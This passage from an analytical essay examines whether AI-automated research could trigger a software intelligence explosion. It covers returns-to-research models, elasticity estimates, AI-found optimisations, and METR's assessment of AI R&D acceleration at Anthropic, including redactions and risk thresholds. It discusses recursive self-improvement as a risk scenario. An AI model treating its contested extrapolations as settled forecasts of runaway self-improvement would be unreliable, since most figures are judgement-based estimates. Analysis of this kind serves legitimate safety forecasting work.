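Only the first number comes fairly directly from data. Davidson drew on two sources for the second step: small machine-learning experiments, which suggested multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. The later steps rely more on judgement. Without the two upward adjustments, the same proportional cuts would leave r at about 0.4, the bottom of Forethought's range.

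Forethought gives r a 60% chance of being above 1. It spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, and 58% of that scale lies above 1. The 60% therefore reflects Davidson's judgement about the range of r, and the model adds no evidence for it.

The size of an explosion also depends on how much faster research goes at the start. Forethought supposes that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and that each thinks 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Five AI researchers estimated that this would speed up overall AI progress by 2× to 20×, with a geometric mean of 5×. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so it converts this mean to a 10× speed-up in software progress. When the same researchers estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, their answers implied 28×. Forethought settled on a range of 2× to 32×, with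 a median of 8×.

The third ingredient is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Forethought guesses that training could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times more efficient after full automation. In the model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. A loop that starts with r = 1.2 therefore stops accelerating after a sixth of the possible doublings, when software has improved by between 10× and about 460×. Progress then continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

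Forethought ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges:

| AI progress at the recent pace | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2. Forethought expects the software loop to start from systems that already match top human experts in AI research. It thinks that progress thirty times faster than today's, averaged over a year, would require a major paradigm change, though it says it is not very confident in the specific numbers.

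Training time for each new model could still slow the loop, but Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Forethought tested a version of the takeoff model that includes this adjustment and reached the same broad conclusion.

### When experiments run short

The model above makes a generous assumption about compute. Like Greenblatt's estimates, it uses a Cobb–Douglas formula, in which enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is then exactly 1. A more general formula allows other values:

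Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, each equal to 1 at the start. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so output can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). Forethought works through cases with equal weights like these. Unlimited labour can raise output to at most 4 times its starting level if the elasticity is 0.67 (ρ = −0.5), and at most 32 times if it is 0.83 (ρ = −0.2).

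| Research labour | Output at elasticity 0.67 | Output at elasticity 0.83 | Output at elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2.3× | 2.8× | 3.2× |
| 900× | 3.7× | 10× | 30× |
| 1,000,000× | 4.0× | 24× | 1,000× |
| Unlimited | 4× | 32× | no ceiling |

The ceilings also depend on the weights, which Forethought assumed to be equal for simplicity. At an elasticity of 0.67, giving compute a weight of one quarter raises the ceiling from 4× to 16×, while a weight of three quarters lowers it to 1.8×.

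Epoch AI argued that a software explosion would soon stall, using an estimated elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights, that elasticity gives a ceiling of about 6×. Forethought reports that estimates from across the economy imply ceilings between 2× and 100×. It considers a ceiling below 10× implausible for AI research and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

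Forethought argues that compute shortages in this range would matter little while labour was only 10 to 1,000 times greater than today. This is roughly right about the speed of research, but less so about whether research accelerates. At an elasticity of 0.83, adding 1% more labour initially raises output by 0.5%, but once labour has grown 900-fold, another 1% raises output by only 0.2%. If r was 1.2 at the original balance of labour and compute, it would have fallen to about 0.5 by then. Research would be ten times faster than before automation, but the self-improvement loop would already be weakening.

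### Measuring the elasticity at AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' choices. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from the data company PitchBook, wages from financial statements and job postings, and compute prices from GPU rental rates.

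Compute has become much cheaper relative to staff. A company that can easily replace one with the other should respond by using far more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted

ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

with a separate constant for each company. The slope σ is the elasticity of substitution, and it came out at 2.58, which means that compute and labour are easy to substitute.

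Their second version replaces research compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. This number is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. With this change, the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

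The same history can give both answers, as a hypothetical company shows. Suppose the price of compute falls to a quarter, wages and headcount stay the same, and the company's research compute grows 16-fold. Compute per employee has grown 16-fold in response to a fourfold change in relative prices, so the elasticity is 2. But suppose the company's largest training runs also grew 16-fold. Each near-frontier experiment then uses 16 times as much compute and costs four times as much, so the company runs as many per employee as before, and the elasticity measured in experiments is 0.

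Whitfill and Wu see problems with both versions. If the first were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the slope, but the slope changed a great deal. The second relies on weaker data, because they had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. But Epoch AI estimates that far more compute went to research and development that year than to final training runs.

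The assumption is especially awkward for the second version, because it puts training compute on both sides of the equation. The regression effectively tests whether companies with the same training compute employed fewer people when staff were relatively expensive. They didn't, so the elasticity came out near zero. But the headcounts also include people who sell and run products, so the near-zero result is weak evidence that research needs frontier-scale experiments.

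The first estimate is probably too high for a different reason. If better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, the effective price of compute has fallen further than rental rates suggest. Suppose the invented company's algorithms became four times as efficient. Its effective compute per employee then grew 64-fold while the effective price fell to a sixteenth of its original level, so the elasticity is 1.5 instead of 2. This correction moves the estimate towards 1 but not below it.

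The difference matters because Whitfill and Wu find that an elasticity below 1 rules out a software explosion in their model unless new ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, even a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion, which they think fairly implausible. When the elasticity is exactly 1, the condition for an explosion is that r is above 1. When the elasticity is above 1, the condition no longer depends on compute, and an explosion is easier to reach.

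*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, re-estimates r using figures for AI labs. It puts annual growth rates at about 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for labour and 1.1 for software, or 3.7×, 2.3× and 3× a year if these are continuous rates. The post gives compute a weight of two-thirds and labour one-third. Combined research input therefore grew at a rate of about 1.15, which gives returns of about 0.96 (1.1 / 1.15). With compute fixed, only labour's third of the input can grow, so r drops to about 0.32.

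Forethought's median is nearly four times higher, partly because Davidson doubled r to allow for AI researchers becoming more capable. Doubling 0.32 gives only 0.64, still well below 1. The weight on compute matters at least as much. If it were one-third instead of two-thirds, the same growth rates would give r ≈ 0.73, and doubling that would give about 1.46.

### Taking out the gains from growing compute

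The estimates of r have another weakness if some past algorithmic gains grew with compute, as the transformer's probably did. A commenter under Josephson's essay pointed out that larger training runs may have sustained the pace of algorithmic progress. If so, diminishing returns would be much steeper with compute fixed than they appear in the historical record. The commenter considered this problem separate from the shortage of compute for experiments.

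A simple correction shows how much it could matter. Suppose a share s of past software doublings came from old advances becoming more valuable as compute grew. Research produced only the rest, so at fixed compute the returns are

(1 − s) × r

With r = 1.2, any share above 17% brings the result below 1. These values are illustrative:

| Share s | r at fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.20 |
| 10% | 1.08 |
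| 17% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.60 |

At one extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats all algorithmic progress as a by-product of spending on compute. This is equivalent to setting s at 100%, which rules out a software-only explosion by assumption.

In Forethought's comparison, holding compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP gave only about half as many total doublings as letting it grow. This would put the real share, s, at roughly 49%.

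However, new advances are worth much less at 10¹⁸ FLOP than they would be to a company that froze its compute at today's scale. Such a company would therefore lose only the growth in an advance's value that comes from adding compute after adopting it. In Gundlach and colleagues' revised figures, the transformer's advantage grew from about 77× at 2017 compute to 352× at 2023 compute. That growth accounts for about 19% of the doublings in their 3,360× total. Removing it would lower r from 1.2 to about 0.97.

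Applying either share to 1.2 also counts part of the problem twice, because Davidson had already cut r from 3 to 1.7 to allow for the fixed scale of hardware. He based the cut on two estimates of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which measured progress towards a fixed level of performance, estimated every 16 months. Davidson multiplied r by 9/16, which is the same as assuming that s is 44%. With 49% instead, his median would have been about 1.1, and with 19%, about 1.7.

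So compute-dependent gains don't by themselves show that the loop would fade. They remove most of the margin in Forethought's estimate, but Davidson's median already reflects a correction of about the right size. The correction also assumes that there are as many undiscovered advances at one scale as at any other. If there are more to find at larger scales, r could be higher than the historical record implies.

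### Making fixed compute go further

The ceilings in the constant-elasticity formula assume that experiment compute is a fixed input, but researchers need experiments, and Forethought points out that more efficient algorithms let the same chips support more experiments as well as more AI researchers. If the number of experiments and the number of AI researchers double together, research output doubles at any elasticity and the ceiling disappears, because neither input becomes scarce relative to the other. In the Cobb–Douglas model with equal weights, r would also double.

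This reply is weaker for compute-dependent advances. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 100 in the largest training run but only by a factor of 2 in small experiments. The company's next model improves enormously, but the company can run only twice as many small experiments. Research labour then grows faster than the number of experiments, so the shortage returns, though more slowly than before. Even if every past advance had been easy to find, gains that grow with compute would limit how many more experiments efficiency improvements allow on a fixed supply of chips.

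Sceptics also object that the experiments that matter may be those near frontier scale. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms don't let a company run more of these, because they make the largest run and the experiments more powerful by the same factor. A company could avoid this by extrapolating from smaller experiments, but to keep pace with labour, the fraction of its compute that each experiment uses would have to halve whenever the number of AI researchers doubled. Judging by published forecasts of pre-training loss, there is room for about ten such halvings.

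Better research judgement would also help by reducing the number of experiments needed for each discovery. Estimates from manufacturing don't capture this because they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Their median estimate was 6× with no added compute, which is above the 4× ceiling at an elasticity of 0.67. This is only a guess by eight people, but it suggests that ceilings calculated from headcounts alone are too low.

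Forethought also doubts that the formula holds over such a wide range. Economists usually estimate elasticities from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but automation could change it a thousandfold or more. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because businesses eventually reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. AI researchers working at many times human speed might reorganise a laboratory within days or weeks. They could also focus on progress that needs few large experiments, such as better tools and instructions for existing models.

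*Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* points out that Epoch AI, Davidson, and Whitfill and Wu all modeled the question with the same constant-elasticity formula. If the formula is wrong at extreme ratios, their disagreement over the elasticity may matter less than it seems. The post compares the formula with a model in the style of the economist Charles Jones.

These replies make a hard ceiling of 4× unlikely, but most are arguments about what AI systems might do, with little measurement behind them. Davidson, who finds the bottleneck argument unconvincing, still gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone will increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year.

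### The case for a weak loop

In September 2026, Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, made one of the strongest sceptical claims. He calculated that on current data the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure of strength is equivalent to r, then r is between 0.1 and 0.2, which is below the bottom of Forethought's range. On the same scale, the loop in the Effective Altruism Forum post would have to be about three times stronger to sustain itself.

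Naam doubts that the returns from self-improvement will ever accelerate, though he doesn't expect slow progress. He thinks AI will probably become able to improve itself without human help, and that it already exceeds people in areas such as chess and parts of mathematics, where a program can check every answer. But he thinks a runaway loop would require a major conceptual breakthrough. This is close to Josephson's view that takeoff depends on finding rare, large advances.

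Some of Naam's evidence is about when full automation will arrive, rather than about r, which describes what happens afterwards. On internal research tasks, OpenAI's models reached an 80% success rate without human help only when the tasks would take a person about 15 minutes. Based on benchmarks, Naam would have expected about four hours for one of the models OpenAI was using. This is a good reason to think that full automation is further away than benchmarks suggest, but the loop could still accelerate once a company gets there.

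The growth model can also represent both reasons Cunningham and colleagues gave for doubting that full automation guarantees acceleration. Ideas that get harder to find mean a large β, and a shortage of some other input matters most if the elasticity is below 1. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett put more weight on the shortage. According to Forethought, they doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold.

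The two camps disagree mainly about numbers that nobody has measured well: the weight on compute, the elasticity, and how much more research a more capable AI system produces. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes measuring some of them directly. A company could, for instance, give similar research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare their progress. Random budgets would avoid the guesswork about wages and chip prices in Whitfill and Wu's data. But if the budgets differed by only a factor of ten, researchers would still have to extrapolate to a laboratory with a thousand times more labour per chip.

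## What AI systems have contributed to AI research so far

AI systems already do part of the research at the companies that build them, so their record should give some idea of how easily they find compute-dependent advances. However, most of their published discoveries are ways to make existing code run faster rather than compute-dependent advances. A computer can confirm these speedups within minutes.

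### Faster code

The best-documented case is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). A person gives AlphaEvolve a program to improve and a second program that scores the result. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code, the scoring program tests each version, and the best versions become starting points for the next round. The method works only where a computer can score the results many times over.

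Google has used several of the results. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. A better way of dividing up large matrix multiplications made that operation 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by only 1% because the operation takes up about a twentieth of that time. These improvements get more out of a fixed stock of chips, but it would take about 18 savings of 1% to equal one of the 1.2× multipliers that Amodei says companies find frequently.

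Anthropic tests models on a similar problem, giving them code that trains a small language model on ordinary processors and asking them to make the code as fast as possible. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's best model achieved a speedup of about 3× in May 2025 and about 52× in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

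That is a remarkable improvement in programming ability, but 52× is not a compute-equivalent gain. The size of the speedup depends on how slow the code was to begin with, and engineers at a leading AI company have already spent years optimizing theirs. A model can also achieve a large speedup by applying tricks that engineers already know.

Both cases are easy to check because a faster version of an operation should give the same answer as the slow one, so a company only needs to test whether it does and how long it takes. The company can time a few training steps at full size on the real hardware, as with most of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue that took negligible compute to develop. Josephson's argument never implied that AI systems would struggle to find improvements like these, so AlphaEvolve's success is only weak evidence about the advances he had in mind.

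### Better designs

Finding a better architecture or optimiser is harder, because testing each candidate takes a training run and the result may change with scale. Computers had some success at this too, even before anyone was using language models as researchers.

In *Primer* (2021), So and colleagues at Google ran an evolutionary search over small programs that define a transformer. The search trained each candidate briefly, then kept and altered those with the lowest loss. It found two useful changes, one of which was squaring the output of ReLU, a common activation function. In a model with 1.9 billion parameters, the new design matched an ordinary transformer's performance with a third of the training compute. The researchers also found that its advantage increased with compute, so by their measurements an automated search on small models had found a compute-dependent advance.

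Nvidia later used the squared activation function in Nemotron-4 340B, which took about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. This confirms that the change works in a very large model, but Nvidia didn't publish a comparison with and without it at that size. People designed the search and decided what it could alter. Still, *Primer* is a counterexample to the claim that compute-dependent advances can only be found in large experiments.

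Language-model agents now work on problems of this kind. One public venue is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The contest has already produced one optimiser for very large models, Muon, which a person invented, so it is a sensible place to watch for another. By April 2026, agents were contributing as well, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models) published a note classifying the contributions of agents and people.

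There seems to be no public case, however, of an agent devising a new architecture or training method that a company then confirmed in a frontier-scale run. This is only weak evidence that agents can't do it, because a company with such a valuable discovery would have good reason to keep it secret.

### Research without an automatic score

Much research has no program that can score the results. Somebody has to decide which question to ask, which experiment would answer it and whether the answer is convincing.

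Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They used two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions judged the two results and rejected both. A further run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

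Two questions is a small sample, and the judges had already worked on their own answers, which may have made them harder to please. But the split between engineering and research fits the other evidence. The agents could build and run the experiments, but they didn't produce a result that the experts would accept. If this is typical, extra agents would increase the number of experiments a company can set up by much more than the number it learns from. A company with fixed compute needs to learn from more of its experiments, because its chips limit how many it can run.

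OpenAI made a more optimistic claim in September 2026, when it announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and according to Help Net Security, a person still had to step in on over half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours. Because OpenAI's claim allows for human help, it is compatible with its models reliably doing only much shorter tasks, of about 15 minutes, on their own.

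Using its own models as raters, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from this trend and expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and to have almost fully automated it by the end of that year. But these percentages don't measure how much Claude contributes to progress. If the 26% is mostly work that is easy to specify, the other 74% could include nearly all the decisions that determine whether a new idea is any good.

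### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These measures all describe what AI systems do, but not how much faster AI improves as a result. METR published the first detailed outside attempt to measure that speedup, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on 5 November 2026.

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute records, measures of algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning, headcounts, staff surveys and the amount of compute used by the company's AI agents. They also interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic withheld some information that it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment,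 but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR's team was initially sceptical because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute. They thought a large acceleration would probably require a notable increase in some other input. By the end, most of the team believed Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3× or 3×.

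#### The benchmark trend

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined scale like the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7× with its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the company hadn't released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared and an unchanged rate otherwise. The unreleased models make a lasting change look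 more likely.

The confidence interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include in the fit. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1× to 2.9×, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The estimated acceleration also depends on which developers are included, and it dropped to 1.4× when METR included models from every company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, they could distort the trend before October 2025 and therefore the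 estimate of how much progress sped up. METR also considered that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

Benchmarks favour tasks with easily checked answers, and AI systems have made most of their own discoveries on the same kind of task. METR doesn't know how far the improvement extends to less well-specified work. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about public models two weeks later in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, finding that the models' ability to help with AI research is rising fast and getting harder to measure. But METR also saw signs that AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, so the error could go in either direction.

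#### How much of it is due to AI

A faster trend could have causes unrelated to AI doing research. Before the assessment, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the apparent jump rested on a single data point and might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute. METR had the company's compute records and was confident that training compute had not started growing faster.

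Another candidate is the shift to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to these models. But that shift began well before October 2025, so METR's baseline already includes part of it. Better reinforcement learning could still have contributed later.

METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. METR judged that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. This estimate is subjective and very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

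In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, the staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May it had criticised a similar survey because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

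The amount of code is a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), who works at METR, argued that if each line is as useful as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents at least double a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. As an illustration, if research output is a Cobb–Douglas product of code and all other inputs, with a weight of one-third on code, then eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^(1/3), or 2. With a weight of one-fifth, it multiplies output by only about 1.5. If AI writes longer or less useful code than people did, the effective increase in code is also smaller than eightfold.

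The interview findings about experiments bear more directly on Josephson's argument. One researcher recalled that coding up a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened. With AI help, people now try far more of them. Labour had been the limit on those experiments. If compute had been the limit, faster coding would have lengthened the queue for chips instead of letting people run more experiments.

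AI still worked mainly as an assistant. METR reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" and METR expected such contributions to play a larger role soon. Agents could still speed up discovery by testing more of people's ideas, even if they don't find a breakthrough like the transformer by themselves.

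METR saw no evidence of an important bottleneck in algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiment compute or data over the following 12 months. It said it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

#### The missing evidence

Readers can check little of this for themselves. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of the bottlenecks. METR wrote that the public must therefore rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

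Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could become "a roadmap for others to go faster". That worry is reasonable, but the same details would let outsiders judge whether the speed-up is likely to last. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

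The process had two other weaknesses. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. Bot Mutiny reports both from METR's disclosures.

Anthropic's earlier public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. In August, its public risk report described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, a private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version understated the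 acceleration. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Some readers drew stronger conclusions. Ajeya Cotra of METR, commenting on her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own policy. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. That relies heavily on a finding METR said it wasn't confident in.

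The estimate surprised people who had thought carefully about the question. Ryan Greenblatt, who had argued against Josephson that small experiments can be very informative, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15× to 1.3× during the year, according to Mowshowitz.

### Faster progress without faster growth in compute

If compute had tightly limited progress at Anthropic, extra research labour should have made little difference. METR's estimate is evidence against such a tight limit, provided AI did cause most of the acceleration. But Anthropic's compute was still growing, so we can't tell from the estimate what would happen if that growth stopped.

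By a rough calculation, AI may have about doubled the pace of software progress. The calculation sets the old pace of overall progress at 100 points a year and follows Forethought in attributing half to growing training compute and half to software. If compute still adds 50 points a year, an overall acceleration of 1.9× means that software now adds 140, or 2.8 times as many as before. On METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, 72 of those points come from AI, and software would add only 68 without it.

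Now suppose the company freezes its compute. It loses the 50 points from larger training runs, plus the gains that old compute-dependent advances were getting from compute growth. Estimates based on the studies by Gundlach and colleagues put those gains at between 19% and 49% of past software progress, or about 10 to 25 points. The table repeats the calculation for METR's other estimates.

| Estimate of the acceleration | Total points a year | Points from software | Points left just after a freeze |
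|---|---|---|---|
| None (the old pace) | 100 | 50 | 25–40 |
| 1.1× (lowest alternative) | 110 | 60 | 35–50 |
| 1.4× (all developers) | 140 | 90 | 65–80 |
| 1.9× (main estimate) | 190 | 140 | 115–130 |
| 2.9× (highest alternative) | 290 | 240 | 215–230 |

Under the main estimate, a company that froze its compute today would still improve its models slightly faster than Anthropic did before October 2025, but under the all-developer estimate it would improve them more slowly. Both comparisons apply immediately after the freeze. From then on, the company's experiment compute would also stop growing, and its experiments would have to share a fixed number of chips with a growing population of AI researchers.

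METR's finding about compute covers training compute, so it doesn't rule out that Anthropic's experiment compute grew faster than before. If it did, some of the extra progress came from running more experiments rather than from making better use of the same number. METR's finding that experiment compute wasn't a major bottleneck applies to the next 12 months at a company that is still adding chips.

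The speed-up also can't be used to work out how low the ceiling on research with scarce experiments might be. If staff really were 12 times as productive, Forethought's equal-weight formula would predict 2.4 times as much research output on fixed compute at an elasticity of substitution of 0.67, 3.0 times at 0.83 and 3.5 times at 1. The main estimate of 2.8× is within that range, and its uncertainty covers all three values. Yet an elasticity of 0.67 implies a ceiling of 4×, while an elasticity of 1 implies no ceiling. The predictions differ widely only once labour has grown much further, so a company could have a speed-up like Anthropic's for some time before finding out that it was close to a limit.

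METR saw internal estimates of algorithmic efficiency that might show which kind of advance was responsible, but Anthropic redacted them. Based on the public evidence, the extra progress could have come from many small improvements that AI helped people test, from better training data, or from a large compute-dependent advance that people found in late 2025 and whose benefit grows with each larger run. In the last case, much of the acceleration would fade if compute stopped growing, and the range in the table would be too optimistic.
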